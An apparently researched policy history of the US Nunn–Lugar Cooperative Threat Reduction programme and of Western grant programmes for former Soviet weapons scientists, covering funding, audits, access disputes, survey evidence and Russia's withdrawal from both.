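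Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, proposed that the United States help to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The Congressional Research Service's 2012 history, *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, says they and their allies feared that several republics might keep nuclear weapons, that someone might steal or sell a warhead, and that materials and knowledge might reach other countries. In November 1991 the Senate approved their amendment by 86 votes to 8. It let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help destroy the weapons, move and store them safely, and prevent their spread. The Pentagon later named the effort the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme.

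### Defence or charity

Foreign aid was unpopular in Congress. Earlier that autumn, Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had dropped a plan to spend up to $1 billion of defence money on humanitarian aid to the Soviet Union. Nunn and Lugar's amendment covered only weapons, so its supporters could present it as defence. Senator Joseph Biden said the United States would be "assisting ourselves". William Perry, defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, called the programme "defense by other means".

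Opponents replied that the programme was still foreign aid and that the defence budget should pay for American forces. This argument recurred over the next 20 years and shaped what the programme could do. The 1991 law required the president to certify that each recipient was committed to, among other things, investing substantial resources of its own in the work, forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate needs, and helping the United States verify the destruction. A 1993 law called for the use of American technology and expertise where feasible, especially from private companies. The Pentagon supplied recipient governments with goods and services rather than cash.

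Congress also removed work that looked like charity. In 1994 it allowed the programme to provide housing for officers who lost their posts when their missile units closed. The Congress elected that November banned spending on this housing and on environmental clean-up at old bases. Housing would have given the officers a personal reason to accept the closures, but it was hard to defend as a military expense.

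Using the defence budget also had a drawback. For the first two years the programme had no money of its own, so officials had to take up to $800 million from other Pentagon accounts. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports that officials lost access to $212 million of the first year's money because they failed to transfer it in time. They blamed slow negotiations and changing plans, and said they had also struggled to find accounts to draw on for the second year. By June 1994 the programme had paid out only about $50 million.

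Congress gave the programme its own appropriation from fiscal year 1994, and spending rose sharply by the middle of the decade. The separate appropriation probably reduced resentment within the Pentagon, because the programme no longer had to take money from other offices. It also helped that the Clinton administration was keener on the programme than some officials under the first President Bush had been, and had by then signed most of the necessary agreements. Once its funding was secure, the programme began to budget much as other programmes do. Officials told GAO that they would keep requesting $400 million a year because they believed Congress found that figure acceptable. They had not estimated the total cost of the work.

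### Dismantling Ukraine's missiles

Ukraine's SS-19s, liquid-fuelled intercontinental missiles in underground silos, show how a project worked. In May 1992 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in 1991, and promised to send all their warheads to Russia.

Before any money could be released, Ukraine had to sign an "umbrella agreement" covering customs and the legal protection of American staff, and then a separate agreement on missiles and launchers. The second was signed nearly a year late, which delayed the first $135 million. In Washington, a steering group chaired by the National Security Council set the priorities. Its members included the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

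The Pentagon then arranged to supply fuel, cranes, cutting tools, computers, incinerators and a plant to neutralise the missiles' toxic propellant. It planned to cover more than 70 per cent of the estimated cost of dismantling Ukraine's missiles and launchers. Ukrainian crews removed the warheads for shipment to Russia, drained the missiles and destroyed the silos. START I required the owner to blow up or dig out each silo and leave the hole open so that the other side's satellites could see it.

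At first the programme mostly supplied equipment and left the recipients to do the destruction work. By the mid-1990s the recipients said they were falling behind and could not afford to finish, so the Pentagon hired American companies to manage the work. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001) reports that equipment fell from 45 per cent of the aid in 1994 to less than 1 per cent in 2000. Contracts for services in the recipient countries had fixed prices, and the Pentagon paid for each stage only after an American official had inspected and accepted the work.

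A separate audit checked what had happened to the equipment. A Pentagon team gave 30 days' notice, visited a site and compared what it found with an inventory. It could visit each project no more than three times a year. The auditors confirmed, for example, that a crane was in the right place and in use, but did not assess whether the project was good value. Intelligence analysts added what they knew from other sources and studied whether a proposed project might strengthen the recipient's armed forces.

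No audits had taken place by October 1994, almost three years after the law passed. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) found that the Pentagon's accounting report to Congress came out nearly five months after the date on its cover and listed deliveries inaccurately. In 2000 the Pentagon carried out only 14 of its 23 scheduled audit visits, mainly because of a dispute with Russia over the rules. START I provided a better check on the destruction itself, because it let the United States count the remaining launchers by satellite and inspection.

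Ukraine's newer, solid-fuel SS-24 missiles were harder to destroy. The two governments could not agree on how to dispose of the rocket motors, and for a time the Pentagon stopped asking for new money. Later it paid to store 160 of the motors safely and bought each empty casing once Ukraine had removed the propellant. By 2011 Congress had provided about $591 million for eliminating strategic weapons in Ukraine.

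### What the ministries gained

The work helped both sides carry out START I, which limited the former Soviet states to a combined 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads within seven years of taking effect. The Russian armed forces got help with destruction that the treaty already required, and the Pentagon got rid of weapons that had been aimed at the United States.

Russia's atomic energy ministry, Minatom, had the most to gain. Carnegie Endowment and RANSAC's *Reshaping U.S.–Russian Threat Reduction* (2002), which presents the findings of a group of Russian, American and European specialists, calls it one of the programme's stronger supporters in Moscow because so much of the activity was in its sector. Minatom wanted a new store for plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads, and said a shortage of space would eventually slow its work. Some American agencies thought the defence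 ministry's existing stores had enough room, but Minatom had argued against using them. The United States provided $387 million towards building the new store, at Mayak in the Urals.

The Russian defence ministry was more cautious than Minatom, which was gaining a building, because cooperation risked revealing how the ministry guarded its weapons. It accepted armoured blankets to protect warheads on the move, improved railway wagons, and fencing, but kept Americans out of its warhead stores until 2003.

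In Washington, the programme created a group of officials and contractors with a practical interest in keeping it going. In *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (Sokolski and Riisager, 2002), a working group critical of the programme complained that its political and budgetary support had "all but institutionalized" it. Earlier arms agreements had often lacked such support. But this support was for the projects, and there is little sign that it made the rest of the Pentagon more willing to cut American weapons.

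### What the programme destroyed

The figures below come from the Pentagon's last scorecard, published in May 2013, as reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The percentages here are reductions as a share of the weapons that existed in about 1994. The scorecard measured progress against lower targets for 2018, so its percentages were higher.

| | About 1994 | Removed or destroyed by May 2013 | Share |
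|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |

The programme also improved security at 24 warhead storage sites and helped transport 616 trainloads of warheads to safer storage or dismantling. Congress authorised about $8.8 billion for the Pentagon's part of the work between fiscal years 1992 and 2012.

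"Deactivated" means that crews took the warheads off their missiles or bombers. Russia dismantled its warheads itself and did not want American help. The three other republics had held roughly 3,000 strategic warheads, and the last of these left for Russia in November 1996. The missiles from Belarus also went to Russia, which planned to deploy them again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore overstates the programme's results when it credits it with destroying all the missiles and warheads in the three countries.

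### What treaties would have achieved anyway

The scorecard does not show how many of these weapons would have been eliminated without American money. In 1994 GAO concluded that Pentagon officials had overstated Russia's need for help. The Soviet Union and then Russia had been dismantling missiles under treaties for decades, and Russian officials said they had eliminated more than 400 launchers in the previous four years. At that rate, Russia could meet its START I limits in five years, two years before the deadline. The Pentagon officials then conceded that Russia could comply without aid, but argued that the money would speed up the work and help with deeper cuts under a second treaty.

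GAO told Congress in 2003 that the most important progress so far had been in helping Russia eliminate the missiles and bombers that START I required it to give up. Much of the programme's best-known work was therefore in the area where Russia had needed help least in 1994. The aid may well have made destruction faster and safer, but the scorecard does not show how many weapons Russia would otherwise have kept.

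The case for Ukraine and Kazakhstan is much stronger. Ukraine lacked Russia's equipment and experience, and GAO judged that the aid appeared crucial to dismantling in both countries. The money may also have influenced the decision to disarm. Turpen (2007), of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, credits American diplomacy and promises of assistance with persuading Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up nuclear weapons. Ukraine had other reasons as well. A January 1994 deal gave it reactor fuel in return for its warheads, and that December the United States, Britain and Russia gave it security assurances. Nobody can say whether Ukraine would have agreed without the dismantling aid.

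Russia joined the international ban on chemical weapons, but in 1994 it lacked the technology to destroy its stockpile safely, and American officials expected it to treat funding the work as a low priority. The Pentagon offered to build a plant at Shchuch'ye, in western Siberia, to destroy nerve agent. The House of Representatives objected that the stockpile was more of an environmental problem for Russia than a threat to the United States, and Congress blocked construction money for 2000 and 2001. Congress later resumed funding on several conditions, including that Russia spend at least $25 million a year on the plant. Shchuch'ye opened in March 2009 and had destroyed more than 2,365 metric tons of nerve agent by September 2011.

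START I did not require better locks and alarms at warhead stores. The money probably made the most difference where Russia had no obligation to act and little inclination to pay. Those results were also harder to count than destroyed missile silos.

### Whether the aid paid for new Russian weapons

Some senators warned in 1991 that the aid would let Moscow spend less on dismantling old weapons and more on building new ones. Sending equipment instead of cash does not solve this problem, because if the Russian armed forces had already planned to buy a crane, a free American one would let them spend that money on something else. GAO's findings strengthen the objection, because a country that could meet its obligations alone could presumably have paid for at least some of the work. Russia also kept modernising, and put a new intercontinental missile, the Topol-M, into service in the late 1990s.

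Sokolski and Riisager's working group added that the Pentagon and other departments had monitored aid to Russian weapons institutes poorly, and that in some cases the aid might have helped maintain Russia's ability to make weapons. It also noted that Russia was agreeing a $300 million arms deal with Iran while supporters were seeking another $316 million for the programme.

The best reply to the freed-money objection is that aid frees money only if the recipient would otherwise have paid for the same work. Russia was unlikely to spend heavily on destroying chemical weapons in the 1990s, so American help freed little money there. In 2000 GAO doubted that Russia would ever pay its agreed share of the projects' costs. That was a serious complaint, but it also suggests that much of the work would not have happened without American money. The objection is strongest for Russian missiles, which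 Moscow had both the means and the obligation to destroy. Even there, the United States gained something if the aid led Russia to destroy them sooner, though Russian officials never said how much it sped up the work.

The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of liquid fuel from Russian missiles. In 2002 Russia said it had no fuel to send, because it had used much of it to launch space rockets. The failure gave critics an easy example, but supporters answered that it was an exception in a programme that had spent more than $4 billion.

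### The dispute over access

In 2001 GAO found that the Pentagon could reasonably account for at least 95 per cent of the aid by value. Most of the rest was equipment at sites that Americans could not visit. It included equipment that Russia kept for storing and moving nuclear warheads, which was some of the most dangerous work in the programme.

The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for warhead stores, for example. The Russian defence ministry said it would put the fences up itself, but reportedly made little progress. The Pentagon also bought alarms and other equipment, which it could not install because Russia would not let Americans inside. The two sides agreed on limited access in February 2003, and after Presidents Bush and Putin promised to speed up the work in 2005, the Americans finished the planned improvements by the end of 2008. Secrecy had delayed the improvements by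 years, leaving the warheads less secure than they could have been during that time.

The two governments never agreed on how the United States would confirm that the material stored at Mayak came from dismantled warheads. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996) reported that they had not agreed on how the Pentagon would observe the building's use. Russia began filling it in July 2006 without such an agreement. The modern store made the material more secure, but the Americans could not prove that their money had reduced the supply available for new weapons.

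Congress's conditions could also interrupt useful work. In 2002 the Bush administration would not certify that Russia was meeting its commitments, partly because it doubted Russia's declaration of its chemical weapons. The dispute almost halted the programme twice that year. Congress then let the president waive the certification, but at first for only a year at a time. The specialists convened by the Carnegie Endowment and RANSAC observed that American requests for access made Russians suspicious, and that Russian refusals hardened attitudes in Washington.

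### Why Russia ended the agreement

By 2007 both sides had reasons to stop. Turpen wrote that Russia was flaunting its oil wealth while officials and members of Congress in Washington were looking for an "exit strategy". The 1992 umbrella agreement with Russia, made when Moscow badly needed help, gave American staff legal privileges, and the programme's rules gave American auditors a right to check how Russia used the aid.

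In October 2012 Russia declined to renew the agreement, which was due to expire the following June. Its government said the American proposal was "not consistent with our ideas" about the form and basis of further cooperation. Russia could now afford to dismantle its own missiles and no longer wanted to be treated as an aid recipient.

Three days before the agreement expired, the two governments signed a replacement under a 2003 multilateral framework for nuclear and environmental projects in Russia. Most of the American work on nuclear security could continue, but joint work on dismantling missiles, bombers and chemical weapons stopped, and Russia took over the cost. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017 and met the New START limits in 2018. By then it could evidently pay for the work itself, though it benefited from equipment and a chemical weapons plant that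 the programme had helped to provide.

The replacement lasted less than a year in practice. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the two governments suspended most of their nuclear security cooperation, and Congress restricted resuming work inside Russia. They still cooperated for a time on removing highly enriched uranium from other countries. The programme had given ministries on both sides a reason to work together for two decades, but the ministries could not protect that cooperation from such a serious dispute.

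### The programme without Russia

The Pentagon kept the programme and gave it other work. Congress had allowed projects outside the former Soviet Union as exceptions from 2004 and as a normal part of the programme from 2008. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Fiscal Year (FY) 2016 Budget Estimates*, the United States helped Libya finish destroying its most dangerous class of chemical weapons in June 2014. It also helped an international mission destroy chemicals that Syria had declared. Other projects improved border security and helped laboratories in Africa, Asia and the Middle East detect dangerous germs and store them safely.

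The programme helped Ukraine upgrade laboratories that study disease. Russia seized two of them in 2014 and then accused Ukraine of running a secret biological weapons programme with American support. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this accusation a deliberate misreading of safety work.

The agency that runs the programme grew partly out of the INF inspections, and it still removes dangerous materials from other countries. In August 2026 NNSA (2026), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear security, announced that it and the agency had removed a radioactive cobalt-60 source from Guatemala. This work is useful because a terrorist could put such material in a bomb, but it is a much smaller task than dismantling thousands of missiles.

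The budget has shrunk as well. Congress authorised $522.5 million for the programme in fiscal year 2011, the highest figure in its first two decades. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's new name) *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) shows $282.8 million for fiscal year 2026 and a request for $221.3 million for 2027. The request would cut the budget by 22 per cent and leave it at little more than half the original $400 million a year, before allowing for inflation. The department says the request reflects its new defence strategy and the aim of having allies and partners carry more of the burden. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November, although fiscal year 2027 had begun on 1 October.

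## Research grants for former Soviet weapons scientists, 1992 to 2026

The people who had designed the weapons destroyed under the Nunn–Lugar programme still needed an income. In the mid-1990s Arzamas-16, the closed city where Soviet scientists built their first atomic bomb, had about 20,000 staff but only about a quarter of the research money it had received in the 1980s. Western governments feared that some of these people would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

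In 1992 Russia, the United States, Japan and the European Community agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay weapons scientists to do civilian research without emigrating. Some members of Russia's parliament suspected that foreigners would use the center to learn military secrets, and it did not open until March 1994. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) records that the American share of the funding came at first from the Pentagon's Nunn–Lugar funds. The State Department managed American participation throughout and took over the funding in fiscal year 1996.

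### How a Moscow grant worked

Scientists at an institute wrote the proposal, often with a lot of help from the centre's project managers, since few of the scientists had competed for money before. The centre encouraged them to name a Western collaborator. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996), a chapter of the same assessment, describes the reviews that followed. Russian officials screened each proposal, and so did the governments that might pay for it. In Washington, scientists from the national laboratories judged the research, and officials from several departments checked that it complied with American policy.

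The centre had no rule on how many weapons scientists a project must include, but the United States required at least 60 per cent of the people on any project it funded to have weapons-related experience.

Checking scientists' weapons experience was difficult. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit of an Energy Department programme that paid some of its scientists through the Moscow centre, describes the procedure. Each scientist declared on a form whether they had weapons experience and what kind, such as basic knowledge of nuclear weapons design. The institute's director certified the declaration, followed by the ministry responsible for the institute. The centre's officials told GAO that they could not verify these statements and that the Russian government refused to supply CVs. The system therefore relied on directors whose institutes stood to gain from the money.

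The centre paid scientists tax-free, directly into their personal bank accounts. Many institutes were months behind on wages, and direct payment kept directors from spending the money on something else. The institute could receive separate payments for supplies, equipment and overheads.

A grant covered about half of a researcher's time on average. At Arzamas-16, some 50 projects supported about 1,200 scientists in this way. Grants made up between 10 and 50 per cent of the budget at some of the institutes the National Research Council's committee visited, but less than 2 per cent at the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre in Moscow.

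Researchers reported on their progress every quarter. Each of the centre's project managers monitored about 16 projects and helped with new proposals. Audits were awkward at Arzamas-16 because some of the equipment was in classified areas, and some Russians there suspected that visitors from countries without nuclear weapons were looking for secrets. The audited research was civilian. One team was using a laser to detect leaks from gas pipelines, and another was making miniature sensors that it hoped to sell by the tens of thousands.

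### The other American programmes

The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed in 1993 to set up a sister organisation to the Moscow centre, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU). It began work in Kyiv in 1995 and later opened offices in Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan. Both centres gave research grants, and the State Department managed the American part of both (Congressional Research Service, 2009).

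The Energy Department, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, started its own programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), in 1994. It paired a Soviet-era institute with an American laboratory and, in most of its later projects, an American company. The laboratory proposed and supervised the project, and the company had to match the government's contribution in cash or in kind. The department hoped that the research would lead to a product that created permanent jobs in private business. This was more ambitious than the science centres' main aim of giving people civilian work for a year or two.

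The department's second programme, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, ran from 1998 to 2006. It tried to create jobs in the ten closed cities at the core of the Soviet nuclear weapons complex and to help Russia shrink that complex faster. It depended on an agreement between the two governments and ended when they let that agreement expire.

Besides redirecting scientists, the Pentagon tried to convert former Soviet military plants to civilian production by investing in joint ventures through its Defense Enterprise Fund. According to Fedchenko's (2012) review of the political scientist Sharon Weiner's book *Our Own Worst Enemy?*, only the Ukrainian centre and IPP, of all these efforts, were still fully operating at the end of 2011.

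### The 1996 assessment

In May 1995 the Pentagon asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether the Moscow centre was working. The Academy's committee included Lew Allen, a retired general who had advised on SALT for the NRO. Its members went to Russia in November 1995, and smaller groups returned in May 1996. They dealt with 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists.

By March 1996 the centre had paid at least part of the salaries of about 12,500 people, most of whom had skills related to weapons of mass destruction or missiles. The committee concluded that the centre had met its main objective of giving weapons scientists other work. It thought the research was good and found that most Russian officials and institute managers supported the centre. An official at the atomic energy ministry called it "our only hope", although a few officials and managers complained that foreigners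 were stealing the country's best ideas.

The committee was less impressed by the prospects for permanent work. Russian industry was too weak to buy much research, and the typical weapons scientist knew nothing about finding a customer. A researcher at the Institute of Radioengineering and Electronics had started a company making laser measuring instruments and had more orders than he could accept, but the committee thought he was probably an exception. Western collaborators also often disappointed, and some apparently made no more than one short visit a year.

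The grants also did not reach some of the people who caused most concern. Only 7 per cent of recipients had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which the committee thought far too few given the danger. At Obolensk, a centre of Soviet germ research south of Moscow, half the staff had left since 1990, including many of the best scientists. Their former colleagues did not know, or would not say, where they had gone.

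The committee had good access, but it met only a small fraction of grant recipients, and the centre's own staff helped arrange the visits. The Stimson Center's *Toxic Archipelago*, a study of chemical and biological weapons scientists, also relied on the centre to arrange interviews. Scientists who depended on a grant were unlikely to tell visitors from Washington that it was useless.

The committee could show that grant recipients were doing civilian work, but it had no comparable group without grants, so it could not show how many would otherwise have sold their knowledge. It also thought foreign recruiters posed less risk at Arzamas-16 than elsewhere, because the Russian government tightly controlled movement in and out of the city. Yet Arzamas-16 and the other main design laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, had received more grants than any other institutes. Some of the money therefore went to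 people with very dangerous knowledge who would have found it hard to leave anyway.

### What Russian scientists said they would do

Two surveys measured more directly how willing weapons workers were to work abroad. Tikhonov (2001), in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, questioned people in five closed nuclear cities and three missile enterprises, including the one at Votkinsk, where American inspectors had been watching the gates. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 per cent of employees earned less than $50 a month, and 58 per cent of the experts had taken second jobs. Fourteen per cent wanted to work outside Russia. In the missile enterprises, 21 per cent said they would work in another country's military complex.

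That survey measured hardship and intentions but did not test whether grants made any difference. Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, tried to test this in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied and failed, and 38 per cent had never applied. Ball believed that no earlier study had systematically compared participants in the American programmes with non-participants.

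In a December 2004 talk, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball said that 21 per cent of the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. Among those with Western grants the share was 12 per cent, against 25 per cent among those who had never had one. She concluded that "the programs work". (With half the sample in each group, those two figures would average about 18.5 per cent, not 21, perhaps because some people did not answer every question.)

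The difference is large, but grants may not have caused all of it. The centres chose whom to fund, and a scientist good enough to win a grant probably already had better contacts and more chances of respectable work. Ball also found that scientists in or near Moscow were less willing to go to such countries. If they also won more grants, part of the apparent effect of grants would be due to living near the capital. Researchers can adjust for age or location much more easily than for ambition or patriotism.

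Scientists who had applied for grants and been rejected would have made a better comparison, since they had also sought Western money. However, reviewers may have rejected them for reasons that also affected their prospects. There were only about 70 of them, and the published comparison combines them with people who had never applied.

The sample had a more serious gap because the atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. They instead surveyed people elsewhere whose work could be relevant to weapons. Scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing to move than the others, which is some reason to think the findings apply more widely. But bomb designers in closed cities faced different temptations and much stricter controls than university chemists did.

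The State Department's programme for the Moscow centre also paid for the survey, and Ball's laboratory took part in the Energy Department's work. Despite these ties, the results are still the best evidence that grants were associated with less willingness to work for such states. In addition, 61 per cent of respondents said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more civilian research. But scientists who told an interviewer they would consider a job in Iran would not necessarily have taken one.

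### Expertise that reached Iran

The mass exodus that governments had feared never took place, according to Weiner. Some expertise did leave, however, as when Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for decades at the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute of Technical Physics, the design laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, spent several years in Iran from the mid-1990s. In November 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for detonating high explosives that would be useful in a nuclear weapon. It did not name the expert, but press reports soon identified him as Danilenko.

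The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that he denied helping Iran's nuclear programme and said his work at the Russian institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. His speciality was using explosions to make tiny diamonds, which have industrial uses. His expertise plainly reached Iran, but whether he knew it might help to build a bomb is still disputed. The Moscow centre was already giving grants when he went.

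Iran also approached biologists. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reports that two American journalists found Iranian business cards at several former germ-weapons institutes near Moscow in the late 1990s. The directors acknowledged the Iranians' visits but said they had no interest in weapons work. Two of the people interviewed knew of about half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran.

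Weapons scientists could pass on their knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned of "brain drain through training", in which foreigners came to study at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Only the government could keep such students out, though a research grant might make a teacher less eager to take them.

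These cases do not show that the grants failed, because nobody knows how many more there would have been without them. When GAO criticised the Energy Department's programme, the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2008) replied that the programme had apparently prevented a brain drain, because little nuclear knowledge in hostile countries could be traced directly to Russia. That is reasonable evidence about the whole effort, including Russia's own controls, but weak evidence of what any one programme contributed, and secret help is hard to trace.

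### Whom the Energy Department paid

The 2007 audit is the most detailed look at who received the money. The Energy Department said that IPP had by then supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 people and created 2,790 long-term private jobs. GAO examined 207 of the programme's 929 projects and obtained complete payment records for 97, covering 6,453 people.

Fifty-four per cent of these people claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out, or about $2,900 each. Those who did claim experience averaged about $5,000, so the programme favoured them, but by less than its rules were meant to ensure. The department required at least 60 per cent of the people on each project to have relevant experience from before 1991, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. About 15 per cent of participants were born in 1970 or later and were too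 young to have done much for Soviet weapons programmes.

These figures probably understate the number of weapons experts somewhat. Three officials at American laboratories said Russian law prohibited asking participants about their past, and others thought some Russians had orders not to discuss it. GAO was not persuaded in one such case, because payment records showed the project's scientists had been free to declare their backgrounds. GAO chose its projects by judgement, not at random, so the 54 per cent figure may not hold for the whole programme. Even so, the department could hardly count all 16,770 people as former weapons scientists.

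The department said it reviewed participants' backgrounds in at least eight stages, but GAO found that each reviewer tended to assume someone else had done the checking. Officials at five laboratories said they had neither the time nor the means to verify credentials and regarded it as the department's job. Project teams also changed after approval. The department reviewed 18 names for a Ukrainian project on straw-fired boilers, but 24 people eventually received pay, only five of whom were on the original list. In July 2007 a Russian project leader told the auditors that his institute had never worked on biological weapons, although the American official in charge had been confident that it had. The department cancelled the project that month.

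The job figures were even less reliable. The department relied on American companies and foreign institutes to report how many jobs they had created, and did not check the numbers. One company calculated its figure by dividing what it spent at the institutes by the average salary of a Russian engineer. The Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow had reported 350 jobs from making radioactive isotopes, but its officials told GAO that no more than 160 people there did such work, mostly part time. Nearly a third of the 2,790 jobs were part-time, and people holding them could still work at a weapons institute.

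A project to develop thorium fuel for nuclear reactors shows how quickly such jobs could disappear. The department credited it with 510 jobs at the Kurchatov Institute and other Russian institutes, but more than 400 of these depended on a separate Energy Department contract to study whether thorium fuel could help get rid of plutonium. When both sources of money ended, nobody had brought the fuel to market, and no more than 12 people still worked on anything related to it.

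Physics Today's *US Research Grants Are Critical to Former Soviet Weapons Scientists* (2003) reported that permanent civilian jobs were extremely hard to find. A RAND study for the Energy Department found that by 2005 the number of unemployed or underemployed weapons scientists had fallen considerably. The department cut its estimate of the experts at risk from 60,000 to about 35,000, but continued to base its targets on the older figure.

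GAO recommended that the department reassess the whole programme. The department refused, saying it had already done so. However, its earlier reviews had covered its work with weapons scientists in general and took place before the Nuclear Cities Initiative closed.

### How the departments bent the programmes

Weiner offers an explanation for these problems in her 2011 book, which is based partly on interviews with officials and scientists in several countries. Her main finding, as Fedchenko summarises it, is that institutional interests distorted the original plans. Each department adapted the new task to what it already did, which could shift the programme's purpose.

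The audit illustrates this well, although GAO did not use Weiner's terms. The Energy Department's strength was its network of laboratories, which had experience developing technology with American companies. It gave them the new task and called it the Industrial Partnering Program until 1996, when it chose a name that mentioned proliferation. The laboratories proposed the projects, supervised them and kept part of the money. After criticism from GAO in 1999, the department limited their share to 35 per cent of each project's funding, but it did not apply the limit when it extended the programme to Libya. There, 97 per cent of the money spent up to May 2007 went on management and oversight by the American laboratories.

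Habit also shaped the project files. Every file GAO examined contained a thorough assessment of the project's compliance with export controls, which the department had an office to handle, but none contained a written analysis of whether the participants had worked on weapons, although that was the reason for paying them.

The State Department and the Energy Department could also disagree about whether an institute still needed support. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes, ending its support once they could pay salaries regularly and attract other funding. GAO found the Energy Department running 35 projects at 17 institutes that had already graduated. The Energy Department had no criteria of its own for ending support. As conditions in Russia improved, it expanded its IPP program to Iraq and Libya and used it to promote civilian nuclear power.

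Officials could have produced these results without acting in bad faith. A laboratory that earns money from a programme will naturally notice the scientists who still need help. This financial stake made American laboratories willing to work with their former rivals, but it also made them poor judges of when the work should end.

Weiner's other main finding is that the programmes produced more contact, openness and goodwill than the two countries would otherwise have had, even though they found new work for far fewer weapons scientists than their founders had intended. Foreigners visited parts of Arzamas-16 that had been closed to all outsiders in the 1980s. Soviet scientists who had known little about the work of neighbouring laboratories began to write joint proposals, and by March 1996 more than 100 of the Moscow centre's funded projects involved more than one institute.

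These benefits were real, but their value is hard to judge, and nobody had set up the programmes mainly to produce them. A visiting scientist may learn something useful, such as that a laboratory is half empty, but goodwill between physicists did little to protect the programmes once the governments fell out.

### Whether the grants kept weapons institutes alive

The grants paid for about half of a scientist's time and left the scientist at a weapons institute, which could use the other half for weapons work. GAO pointed out this risk in 1995, and American newspapers reported a draft of its findings under headlines suggesting that the United States might be paying for Russian nuclear and nerve-gas work.

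The 1996 committee found no evidence that the centre's money had supported military research. But a grant could still help a weapons project indirectly, by letting an institute keep a team it might otherwise have lost until the Russian government could pay for weapons again. In 2007 officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed said that IPP money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, and some said it helped keep their facilities running. The younger scientists had no Soviet secrets to sell when they joined, though they might learn some by working there.

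Lincoln Daily News (2011) quoted one critic who thought the Moscow centre's support for such institutes had probably undone whatever good the centre did. Another commentator replied that Russia's military institutes were a much smaller threat to the United States than the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea. The centre's director, Adriaan van der Meer, argued that it had helped build a civilian research community almost from nothing, in a country where 85 per cent of scientists had once worked in military laboratories.

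The centre's officials replied that they had never tried to stop Russia from doing weapons research, only to give its scientists an alternative to selling their skills abroad. On that view, keeping scientists at a known institute under Russian security was an advantage. The 1996 committee preferred part-time support because it brought weapons scientists into contact with foreigners while they were still working within the weapons complex.

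How convincing this argument is depends on which danger one fears more. In 1994 Russia could barely pay its weapons designers, and the more urgent worry was that a few would go to Iran. By 2007 Russia could pay them itself, and the case for foreign support was much weaker, especially for scientists who had never worked on Soviet weapons. The grants redirected scientists' time but did not close any weapons institutes, and only the Nuclear Cities Initiative made shrinking the Russian nuclear complex a main aim.

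Congress tried to direct the money to scientists who had left weapons work. For funds available after fiscal year 1999, it barred IPP from paying anyone currently working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that would carry them, or anyone who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or their missiles. But the department had to trust participants and their directors to report the participants' past and current work truthfully.

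### Russia's withdrawal from the Moscow centre

A senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency told GAO in 2007 that IPP was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk. The Russian government soon applied similar reasoning to the Moscow centre, and on 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree ordering Russia to leave the agreement that had created the centre.

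Moscow gave no official reason. Fedchenko reports that some experts traced the decision to objections that Russians had raised when the centre began. These critics had disliked the influence it gave foreign governments over Russian security and research priorities. They had also seen that institute directors would lose control over how money was shared out if the centre funded selected scientists for particular projects.

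If those experts were right, paying scientists directly made the grants attractive to them but also left the grants with few defenders. It kept the money out of directors' hands, so directors had less to lose when the centre left. They had accepted the arrangement because they were desperate. Sixteen years after the centre opened, Russia could pay its scientists again, and many of the people best placed to defend the centre inside the government had less reason to do so. Russia also decided to end the Nunn–Lugar agreement two years later.

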